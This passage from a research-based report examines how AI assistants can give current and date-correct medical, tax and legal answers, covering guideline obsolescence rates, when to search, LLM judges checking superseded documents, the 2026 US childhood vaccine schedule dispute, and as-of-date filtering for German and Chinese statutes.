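A single expiry period for all medical answers would also be a mistake. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that fixed review dates can waste effort in fields that change slowly and come too late in fast-moving ones. Topics can differ even within one disease. In *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, experts on the Australian stroke guidelines assessed how often each topic needed a new search for evidence, and chose monthly searches in 5% of assessments, three-monthly in 25%, six-monthly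 in 23% and yearly in 30%.

### The chance of a change in 18 months

The Spanish figures allow a rough calculation for a model whose knowledge is 18 months old. Suppose that a recommendation was new at the cutoff. It had a 92.0% chance of still being valid after one year and 85.7% after two. The midpoint, assuming a steady rate of loss during the second year, is:

√(0.920 × 0.857) ≈ 0.888

The chance that the recommendation has gone out of date is therefore about 11%. A treatment plan may rely on several recommendations. If it relies on five, and each goes out of date independently of the others, the chance that at least one has done so is:

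1 − 0.888⁵ ≈ 0.45

The independence assumption matters because one large trial can undermine several recommendations at once. If all five always changed together, the chance would be 11%, so the true figure probably lies between 11% and 45%.

The Spanish recommendations went out of date fastest in their first year, so their risk falls with age, whereas the risk for the US guidelines rises. For a Spanish recommendation that was already two years old at the cutoff, the chance of going out of date over the next 18 months falls to about 7%. The chance that at least one of five such independent recommendations goes out of date falls to about 31%. The deployer should count the months from the effective cutoff if testing has established one.

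### How the law changes

Medical evidence can weaken a recommendation gradually, but a statute usually changes on a known day, as Florida's deadline did on 24 March 2023. The deployer can put some rule changes in a calendar in advance. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts many tax amounts for inflation every year. It announced new figures for more than 60 provisions for tax year 2026 on 9 October 2025 (IRS, 2025), and for almost 70 provisions for tax year 2027 on 5 November 2026 (IRS, 2026).

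One of these is the standard deduction, the amount most taxpayers subtract from their income before calculating their tax. For a single person, it rises from $16,100 in 2026 to $16,600 in 2027, according to *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026). A model with a June 2026 cutoff cannot have learned the new amount, however reliable it is on other tax questions. The old amount is still correct for a return on 2026 income, so the assistant needs to know which year the user means.

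Checking on a fixed schedule can miss some changes. FOX 13 News' *IRS reveals 2026 tax adjustments with changes from 'big, beautiful bill'* reports that a 2025 statute also raised the standard deduction for 2025 itself, to $15,750 for single filers. A service that checked only after the IRS's autumn announcement each year would have missed that increase.

Rates for statutes in general are harder to find, and the best recent ones come from Thailand. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. Some of those decisions date from the 1930s, so the 50.7% is not a yearly rate. In their earlier set of questions on the Thai civil code, 2.3% of the citations went out of date within two years, which is a better guide to the risk after a training cutoff.

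Many amendments don't change the answer to a legal question. In 759 test cases involving amended statutes, the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 and only the wording in the other 331. The size of the edit was a poor predictor of whether the rule had changed. One amendment to the bankruptcy law only replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", but it removed protection from some innocent buyers.

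### Comparing expected harm with the cost of a lookup

An assistant should look up a rule when:

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the remembered rule is out of date, H is the harm if the user acts on it, and C is the cost of the lookup, including the delay. This applies what decision theorists call the value of information. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the idea to a 1966 work by Howard and says that AI agents should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

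*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), since revised with tests from August 2026, reports that a search costs about one cent per question. Suppose C is five cents, which also allows for a few seconds of the user's time. In the table below, the 11% comes from the Spanish data and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Question | Chance of change (p) | Harm (H) | Expected harm | Look it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
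| Dose of a cancer drug | 11% | $10,000 | $1,100 | Yes |
| Deadline for filing a lawsuit | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | Yes |
| Nerve in the carpal tunnel, for a student | 1 in a million | $10 | $0.00001 | No |

The first two decisions would be the same even if the estimates were far off. For the deadline, a lookup is worthwhile whenever the chance of a change exceeds C/H, which is one in a million. A deployer therefore does not need a precise rate of change for high-stakes subjects and can require lookups for all doses and deadlines.

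The check on a dose should also cover whether doctors should still give the drug. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which affects the lining of the urinary tract. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2025 version dropped this recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. A model trained on the 2024 text could give the correct dose of a treatment that the association no longer recommends.

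The answer to the anatomy question, by contrast, is very unlikely to change, so searching for recent changes would add almost nothing. A surgeon asking it has far more at stake than a student, and might reasonably want a second source in case the model is wrong.

### Whether to look everything up

An assistant could avoid these estimates by searching before every answer. The best argument for this policy is that the assistant would then check even the old rules it has no reason to doubt.

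Cost is a weak objection to checking for recent changes in medicine and law. At one cent per question, checking a billion questions costs $10 million. That total matters to the provider of a free general chatbot, but a cent is small compared with the harm from a missed deadline. Thorough research costs more. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the full cost of an answer with search at up to $1.74 per court case for Claude Fable 5.2, which is still little to pay for checking a lawsuit.

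Delay can be a stronger objection to checking. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest cannot wait while an assistant reads several web pages. A hospital can avoid this delay by fetching current emergency doses in advance and checking them on a schedule.

The most serious objection is that a search can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, for instance when it returns an outdated document, the problem that *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines. The decision rule then needs two more terms:

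p × f × H > C + (1 − p) × b × H

Here f is the chance that a lookup fixes an outdated answer, and b is the chance that it spoils a correct one. In Kale's tests, four models using their built-in search correctly answered between 61% and 71% of questions whose answers had changed since training, so 0.7 is a plausible value for f. With p at 11%, even a free lookup does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 9% of correct answers. With p at 1%, the limit is 0.7%.

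High stakes (H) do not justify a poor search, because they multiply both the benefit and the damage it can do. When a rule rarely changes, most searches can only confirm a correct answer or spoil it, so the source has to be very reliable. Kale also tested software that ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. A deployer can therefore get better results than the built-in tool by controlling the search.

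Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured the effect of searching on every question. They asked seven models to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 with no search and 0.86 when it always searched. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only where that helped, but nobody can know in advance which questions those are. For all seven models, always searching did at least as well as letting the model decide when to search, so the results do not support leaving that decision to the model.

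Searching can also make a model less likely to decline questions it cannot answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%.

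They did worst on questions that lacked necessary details, declining to answer only 22% of these when they had search. For example, the answer to "How long do I have to sue?" depends on the state, the type of claim and the date of the injury. An assistant that searches immediately may find a deadline for the wrong state, so it should ask for the missing facts first.

### Whether models choose to search when they should

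Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. On the prompts where Claude chose to search, its factual accuracy was slightly lower than when the researchers switched search off. In ordinary ChatGPT use, travel questions led to searches more often than health questions, although outdated health advice can do more damage.

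A question's wording also affects whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models about news published after their training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% and 99% of questions with a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 82% and 77% of those without one. They rarely searched on textbook questions, and models answered at least 98.5% of these correctly from memory, which supports skipping the lookup for basic anatomy.

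Kale's questions about changed facts used the present tense and words such as "currently", and the models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them. When the models did not search, they got every question wrong. Professional questions often lack such cues, because a user who does not suspect a change has no reason to ask for the "latest" rule.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a tool for searching Thai law, and four never used it, including one trained specifically for legal work. A model that skips the search may also fail to warn the user. When answering without lookup, the models in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) applied superseded statutes and rarely expressed doubt.

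Better instructions may not be enough. Amani and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-chat the search instructions written for o4-mini, a model that searches far more, and its count rose only from 140 to 169. A deployer can instead use separate software to decide which questions need a check before the model answers. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) provides 3,278 questions in seven languages, and a trained classifier, for predicting whether an answer will change over time.

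A general classifier estimates only the chance that an answer has changed, so the deployer has to account for the harm an outdated answer could do. The deployer can do this simply by listing subjects that always require a lookup, such as doses, deadlines and tax amounts. The deployer should then test the service with questions that contain no dates or words like "current", and count how often it searches.

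## Finding the clinical guideline now in force

An assistant that looks up a clinical rule can retrieve a genuine guideline and still give the wrong advice, because the guideline may be for another country, another group of patients or an earlier year. A safe lookup has five steps:

1. Identify the country, the patient group and the body that issues guidelines for them.
2. Find that body's latest version.
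3. Confirm that the body has not replaced, withdrawn or partly amended it.
4. Record its dates.
5. Pass the relevant passage to the model.

Suppose a doctor in Seoul asks an AI assistant which drugs to consider for an adult with obesity. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity issued guidelines in 2018, 2022 and 2024, and its advice changed as new drugs became available. Guan and colleagues use the society as an example of how a treatment can be appropriate under one version and be dropped from a later one. The assistant needs the 2024 guideline, unless the society has issued a newer one.

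### Identifying the guideline and its latest version

The doctor has no reason to mention Korea and may not do so. A hospital can put the country in the assistant's instructions, but a public chatbot has to ask. Without the country, an English-language search is likely to favour American guidelines. The answer will look well sourced, and the clearest sign of the error will be the issuing body named in the citation. A deployer can test for this by asking the same question about patients in two countries whose guidelines differ and checking that the answers differ too.

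An assistant can also find the right guideline but quote a recommendation for a different patient if it does not ask about clinical details such as ejection fraction. *Stale-Document Poisoning* lists beta-blockers after a heart attack among the standard treatments that guideline bodies later withdrew or narrowed. That change concerns patients with a preserved ejection fraction, meaning the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat.

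The best place to find the latest version of a guideline is the issuing body's own website, but software often cannot open it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tried to archive the official pages for 87 changes in medical advice and captured 39; the other 48 blocked automated access or were unavailable. A search tool that is blocked may use a copy from another site, which could be an older version. The deployer can detect this from the failed request in the service's logs and from a citation to a site that doesn't belong to the issuing body. The deployer can then arrange access with the publisher, or have the assistant tell the user that it could not open the official version.

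### Confirming that it has not been replaced, withdrawn or amended

The newest guideline on a topic may no longer be in force. If a medical society withdraws its guideline without issuing another, a search for a later version finds nothing, and the old one appears to be current. The society's website may carry a withdrawal notice that copies elsewhere lack. Conversely, if a society publishes a short update that changes two recommendations and leaves the others in force, a service that discards the older document loses everything the update did not repeat.

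Research papers need a similar check for retractions. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, and PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, marks the entry. Copies downloaded earlier and models already trained on the paper do not change. A service that cites individual papers should look up each one in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database before showing it to the user. A retraction does not cancel a guideline that relied on the paper, because the issuing body makes that decision, but a clinician would want to know about it.

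Some services use a second language model, called a judge, to check whether the documents cited in an answer are still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how well this works. They used internet technical standards rather than clinical guidelines because the publisher of those standards keeps an exact index, which lists each standard's publication date and any later document that replaced it or updated part of it.

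The researchers selected 48 replacements and wrote four matched answers for each. One answer wrongly cited the old standard after it had been replaced. The other three were correct: one cited the new standard, one cited the old standard for a date before the replacement existed, and one cited a different standard that a later document had updated but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence announcing the replacement from the abstracts.

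When given a line from the correct index, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. Ordinary software that looks up the document in the index would catch all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the index, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete index | Same, with a warning that the index is incomplete |
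|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete index than with no index at all, and they usually passed the wrong answers without comment. Results were little better when the index entry read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. With a warning, three judges caught most of the errors they had missed because of the index, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of the 48 partly updated standards as replaced, compared with none when it relied on the index.

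The false alarms matter for medicine because a society's partial update can have almost the same title as the guideline it amends. Without an index, the judges wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 updated standards as replaced, and all of these had nearly the same title as their updates. The judges seem to have treated similar titles as evidence of replacement. The weaker judges also missed many replacements that had new titles. Gemma caught 2 of 15 and Claude caught 7. A clinical guideline that a committee has renamed and rewritten may be just as hard to recognise.

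These are small samples from one unusually tidy collection, so the exact rates will not carry over to medicine, but the results support running the two checks separately. Ordinary software can look up each guideline in the deployer's record of replacements, while a judge without access to the record compares the texts. A person can then examine the cases where the two disagree. The deployer should also test the judge on questions about past dates. In an earlier trial by Shah and colleagues, one open model flagged 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited an old standard for an old date, which would make it too unreliable for reviewing past care.

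### Recording dates and passing on the right passage

A single date on a guideline can mislead. The Korean society's 2018 guideline appeared in a journal in 2019, its 2022 update in 2023 and its 2024 version in 2025. A service that stores only the journal's date might treat the 2022 update as the guideline for 2023 onwards, although doctors may have had it earlier. The record should show when the guideline was issued, when its advice took effect and stopped applying, which document replaced it, and when someone last checked the record.

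The date on which the advice stopped applying is the most useful of these to a model. One experiment in *Stale-Document Poisoning* used 50 changes in official advice or rules where the old version had a clear end date. The researchers gave each model the old document twice, once with a question date when the document was still valid and once with a later date. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the researchers added a statement of when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

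A service should therefore label a passage from the 2022 guideline "replaced by the 2024 guideline" rather than expect the model to work this out from the year. Without that label, the model may give the old recommendation and correctly attribute it to 2022, and a user who didn't know about the newer version would have no reason to doubt the answer.

An outdated passage can also make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the main experiment, the researchers collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each model a question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again and included one sentence stating the old rule. With no instruction to trust the sentence, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document where it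 conflicted with prior knowledge, these rates rose to 66% and 75%.

Medicine was the worst of the four fields. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B abandoned 85%. GPT-5.5 was far more accurate without documents, but it still abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated sentence. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use retrieved text but are poor at rejecting outdated text.

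A real guideline gives a model more information than one bare sentence, so the rates may be lower in clinical use. The experiment still exposes a risk in telling a model to answer only from the documents supplied, as many deployers do to reduce invented answers. This instruction makes an outdated document more harmful, so it is safe only if the service has already removed guidelines that were not in force on the as-of date.

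Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker precaution. The researchers tested it on sets of one current and two outdated documents, and it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. It also places the wrong document higher when a clinician asks about care given three years ago.

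### How much search tools help

Guan and colleagues tested complete search systems on TempoMed-Bench, their set of questions about revised guidelines. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools that can search the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and tools | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
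| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The effect of adding tools ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 14.14. The largest gain was on questions about earlier guidelines, where GPT-5 had started from a low score and still got almost half wrong. For current guidelines, which matter more to most users, the best result was a gain of 5.6 points, and two of the four combinations made accuracy worse. (The scores without tools are higher than these models' 71% on the full test, apparently because this comparison leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".)

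The guidelines in the test came from PubMed Central, which the tools could search, so missing documents cannot explain all the errors. In one case, the system found the right guideline there but answered incorrectly after a general web search returned other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflict between the sources. The case shows that finding the right guideline does not guarantee a correct answer, but one case cannot show how common such errors are, and newer models may handle conflicting sources better.

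### Open web search and curated collections

A curated medical collection, whose editors choose and label the documents, avoids some of these problems. The editors can mark a replaced guideline once for all users, record when its advice stopped applying, and obtain text from publishers that block automated access. But until they add the new guideline, the collection presents the old one as current, and the study by Shah and colleagues suggests that a model will seldom flag the error.

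Open web search can find a guideline on the day of its release, but it also returns news reports, old copies and guidelines from other countries. A service can sensibly take the passage from the curated collection and search the web only for a newer version from the same issuing body. If it finds one, it replaces the passage. The other web pages never reach the model, so they cannot affect the answer.

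Buyers should not rely on a clinical product's score on medical exam questions. Guan and colleagues point out that most medical benchmarks treat knowledge as fixed, so a high score is no evidence that a product finds the guideline in force. A hospital can compare products itself by taking 50 recent guideline changes in its specialties and recording how many days each product takes to reflect them and how often it still cites the old version a month later.

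### When authorities disagree: the US childhood vaccine schedule

The five steps assume that one body issues the guideline and that its latest version applies. Neither assumption was reliable for childhood vaccines in the United States in 2026. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets the national schedule with advice from outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional society for children's doctors, publishes its own schedule.

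On 5 January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending that all children be vaccinated against six diseases: COVID-19, seasonal flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and respiratory syncytial virus. It now recommended these vaccines only for children at higher risk or through "shared clinical decision-making", in which the family and clinician decide case by case. The agency had not consulted its vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. On 26 January the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) released a schedule that broke with the CDC's for the first time in 30 years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* reports that at least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP.

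The AAP and other medical groups sued. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, blocked the January cut. He also blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment of 13 people to ACIP and set aside votes the panel had taken under Kennedy. The government appealed only the decision on the appointments, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). If the government wins that appeal, the panel could meet again, but the win would not by itself bring back the January schedule.

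President Trump then signed an executive order on 10 August announcing the administration's own recommendations. It uses an 11-disease framework similar to the one the court had blocked (Groom Law Group, *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*). In *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026), legal scholars say that such an order can instruct agencies but is not a law and should not be able to change the schedule. The order requires agencies to implement it "consistent with applicable law" (Trump, 2026, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*).

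A search for the current schedule can therefore return at least four documents:

| Document | Date | Status at the appeal hearing on 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier CDC schedule | 2025 | In force again since the March ruling |
| Reduced CDC schedule | 5 January 2026 | Blocked |
| AAP schedule | 26 January 2026 | The society's own advice, which many states follow |
| Executive order | 10 August 2026 | An instruction to agencies that did not change the CDC schedule |

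The federal schedule in force is the oldest document, so a service that ranks by date would choose the wrong one. The 2025 schedule still applies in December 2026 unless the CDC or a court has acted since the hearing, and an assistant has to check for that before answering. The Massachusetts ruling is preliminary. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California has allowed a group of states to pursue a separate challenge to the cuts.

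Secondary sources also disagree on details. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* says the ruling restored the May 2025 version, while Mosbergen says the schedule is the same as in July 2025. The difference could matter for COVID-19, because the lawsuit also challenges a May 2025 directive that removed the recommendation to vaccinate healthy children, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). News reports differ on whether the January cut was from 16, 17 or 18 vaccines or diseases. An assistant should open the schedule itself, name the vaccine in question and leave out the totals.

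### What to tell a parent and a clinician

A parent who asks whether a baby still needs the rotavirus vaccine mainly needs a direct answer. If a check on the day confirms that nothing has changed, the assistant could reply:

> Yes, the CDC's current schedule and the American Academy of Pediatrics both recommend rotavirus vaccine for babies. The CDC tried to change its advice in January 2026, but a court blocked the change. Some babies have medical reasons not to get the vaccine, and the first dose has an age limit, so it's a good idea to ask your baby's doctor about it soon.

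States decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026), so when a user asks about school, the assistant should also ask which state and check its rules.

The answer is harder for a healthy one-year-old and the COVID-19 vaccine, because the two bodies disagree. Mosbergen reports that the federal schedule leaves this to shared decision-making, while the AAP recommends the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. A clinician who asks about it also needs to know the legal position:

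> The CDC schedule in force is the 2025 version, which recommends shared decision-making on COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children. The AAP recommends vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. A federal court blocked the CDC's January 2026 revision on 16 March, and the government has not appealed that part of the ruling. The executive order of 10 August did not change the CDC schedule. Your state health department may follow the AAP.

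The clinician may also ask about insurance or liability. Business Group on Health's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) says that the August order generally does not appear to directly change the requirements for employers' health plans. Liability is less clear. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that Kennedy has warned that clinicians lose the protection of a 1986 law on vaccine injuries if their recommendations diverge from the CDC's list. The assistant should attribute that warning to Kennedy and refer the clinician to a lawyer or insurer.

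### Which authority to follow

Following the government body has practical advantages. The CDC's schedule influences insurance coverage, state school requirements and clinical practice, so departing from it can have consequences a family does not expect. The schedule also comes from a legal process that courts can enforce, whereas a software company has no obvious authority to decide which experts are right.

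A government schedule can be in force and still fall behind the evidence. ACIP had not met between the March ruling and the October hearing, and the administration said the committee lacked the members needed to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. Government lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". An assistant that always followed the CDC would also have repeated the January cut for ten weeks, until the court blocked it.

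The reasons to follow the professional society are its expertise and the evidence behind its advice. The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said in August that no new evidence justified significant changes to childhood vaccination. Courts that compare a doctor with similar medical providers may also treat the society's schedule as evidence of competent care. However, the AAP is accountable to its members, and its schedule has no federal legal force. A rule of always following professional societies also doesn't determine what to do when two societies disagree.

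Reporting both positions lets users see the disagreement and discuss it with a clinician. Two days after the August order, epocrates' *New executive order sets federal childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026) did this for doctors, noting that the AAP recommends several vaccines routinely where the order does not. But a parent may conclude from this that experts are equally divided about every vaccine. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist, told Mosbergen that the order would create "confusion and chaos", and an assistant could add to the confusion by describing the whole dispute to someone who asked about rotavirus.

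When both bodies currently give the same advice for the patient in question, the assistant can give the shared recommendation and mention the dispute in a sentence, as in the rotavirus reply. If their advice differs, it should state each position, say which one is the federal schedule, and leave the choice to the family and clinician. If a clinic has already chosen a schedule, often because its state has, the deployer should make that the default and still show where the other one differs.

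## Finding the law that applied on the relevant date

Many legal questions are about past events, and the law in force on the day of those events usually governs them. The newest text of a statute can therefore be the wrong one to apply. For example, Florida's two-year deadline is current law, but it does not apply to a crash on 10 March 2023.

The principle behind this is called non-retroactivity, and it exists because people can only follow rules that exist when they act. It has exceptions. A German criminal court compares the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and applies the more lenient one, as Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, governs some earlier events too, for example where the old law had a gap, according to Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When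 Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*

Courts also sometimes apply the wrong version of a law. In October 2019 a German appeal court banned evening and Sunday-afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017. The court should have applied the revised limits, which allowed five more decibels, because the stadium's building permit dated from November 2018.

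### Two errors in opposite directions

An assistant can choose a version of a law that is too old or too new. *Asking For An Old Friend*, a study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, includes a hypothetical example of each error.

In the first case, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another home and objects by email ten days later. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a hand-signed letter. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because the German Civil Code required written form. Since 1 January 2025 the code has required only "text form", which includes email, so the objection is valid. An AI assistant that learned the old rule would wrongly tell the tenant that the email does not count.

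In the other case, an auditor negligently overlooks serious irregularities in a company's accounts and approves the accounts on 10 March 2020. The company loses €1.2 million as a result. When the auditor approved the accounts, the Commercial Code capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million for a company of this kind, so the company can recover only €1 million. The legislature has since raised the cap to €1.5 million. A model that applies the current code would put the recoverable amount at €1.2 million, which is €200,000 too high.

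In the auditor's case the as-of date is the date of the faulty audit opinion, even though the loss came later.

### How the German study built its questions

The researchers collected dated versions of six German codes, covering civil, commercial, tax, building and criminal procedure law. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of old versions, so they used buzer.de, a private website. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then wrote questions of three kinds:

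- **Changes after the cutoff.** Software picked a section that had changed after 1 November 2024 and paired it with the previous version. The model confirmed that the change affected something substantive, such as a right or a deadline, and wrote a case set after the change.
- **Older law, one section.** The model wrote a case set while an earlier version was in force, so that today's version would give the wrong answer.
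- **Older law, several sections.** The model chose related sections, drafted a case that required all of them, and added a date on which at least one had different wording.

Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 resulting questions and accepted 312. They rejected the others mainly because the change was only editorial, the outcome was the same under both versions, the question combined separate issues, or the model's answer contained legal errors. The final set has 115 questions on changes after the cutoff, 113 on one older section and 84 on several.

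ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the questions on recent changes, because their training text ended before those changes. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the questions on older law. Each model answered its questions from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval that used a date filter.

### How the as-of-date filter works

The filter removes every version of a section that was not in force on the date in the question. For the auditor's case, the system works like this:

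1. A pattern-matching rule finds the date in the question, 10 March 2020.
2. The system discards all versions that had expired by that date or had not yet taken effect. The version with the €1.5 million cap is therefore no longer available to the model.
3. The language model names the statute that applies, here the Commercial Code.
4. The system turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the six passages with the most similar embeddings among those that remain.
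5. It gives the model the full sections that contain those passages.
6. The model writes its answer from them.

In the other kind of retrieval, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks which sections to open, instead of relying on an embedding search. The two kinds performed about equally well on recent changes, which suggests that filtering by date matters more than the search method. When the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially.

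Embedding search alone cannot identify which version of a law applied on a given date, because successive versions of a section are nearly identical. Article 219 of France's tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. These versions differ by little more than the rate, so their embeddings are almost the same and a search cannot reliably rank the right year first.

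### Why the right conclusion can hide the wrong law

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its conclusion, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the law it applied. A legal expert separately scored 192 of the answers, and the two sets of scores agreed well (a correlation of 0.85), though less well on the cited provisions. The table shows how often ChatGPT-5.1 received full marks on the 115 questions about changes after its cutoff.

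| Setting | Conclusion | Reasoning | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40.0% | 0% | 13.9% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Date filter with embedding search | 83.5% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Date filter with table of contents | 83.5% | 46.1% | 73.0% |

Working from memory, the model reached the right conclusion in 40% of cases but never earned full marks for its reasoning. Many of the questions have only two possible conclusions, such as valid or invalid, so random guessing would get about half of those right. A deployer that scores only conclusions would find web search more than half as good as the date filter, even though it was less than a quarter as good at applying the correct version of the law.

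Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained much more from web search. It got full marks for the version on 55.7% of questions, compared with 5.2% from memory and 70.4% with the filter and embedding search. Web search can therefore find recent amendments, but its success depends heavily on the model and search tool. Claude declined 22 questions when answering from memory, as its instructions allowed, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none.

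The filter also helped with older law. On questions about one older section, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion 35.4% of the time from memory, 63.7% with web search and 78.8% with the filter and embedding search. The figures for ChatGPT-5.2 were 49.6%, 46.9% and 72.6%, so web search slightly lowered its accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 was right only 50.4% of the time even with the filter.

The test favoured the filter in two ways. Every question contained a date that a simple rule could find, whereas real users often write "last spring" or give no date. The collection also came from the same database as the questions, so it always contained the right version. Scores would likely be lower for a deployer whose collection has gaps.

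### Whether models prefer newer law

The German study found only mixed evidence that models favour newer law. The researchers split the questions on older law at 30 October 2014. Average scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the later cases. The gap was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. All of these questions required a version of the law that has since changed, so the gap shows that older law is harder to find on the web. It does not show that a model given both versions would choose the newer one.

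In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in particular years between 2000 and 2025. Accuracy peaked on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the models' training cutoffs. Search did not reliably correct the errors on earlier and later versions, because the search systems they tested rarely put a date in their queries.

The strongest evidence that models favor newer law comes from Huang and colleagues, who collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 to test them. The courts had applied the Civil Code in half of these cases and a statute it replaced in the other half. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that governed the case. A model's score was the number of provisions it named in the right version, divided by the number of provisions that either it or the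 court had named. If the court applied two old provisions and the model got one right but cited the new version of the other, it scored 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the new code where the old law governed. The opposite error never exceeded 14%.

The models could usually identify the law they failed to apply. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly. They also scored above 80% on questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. More reasoning effort did not reliably help, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases at every effort level.

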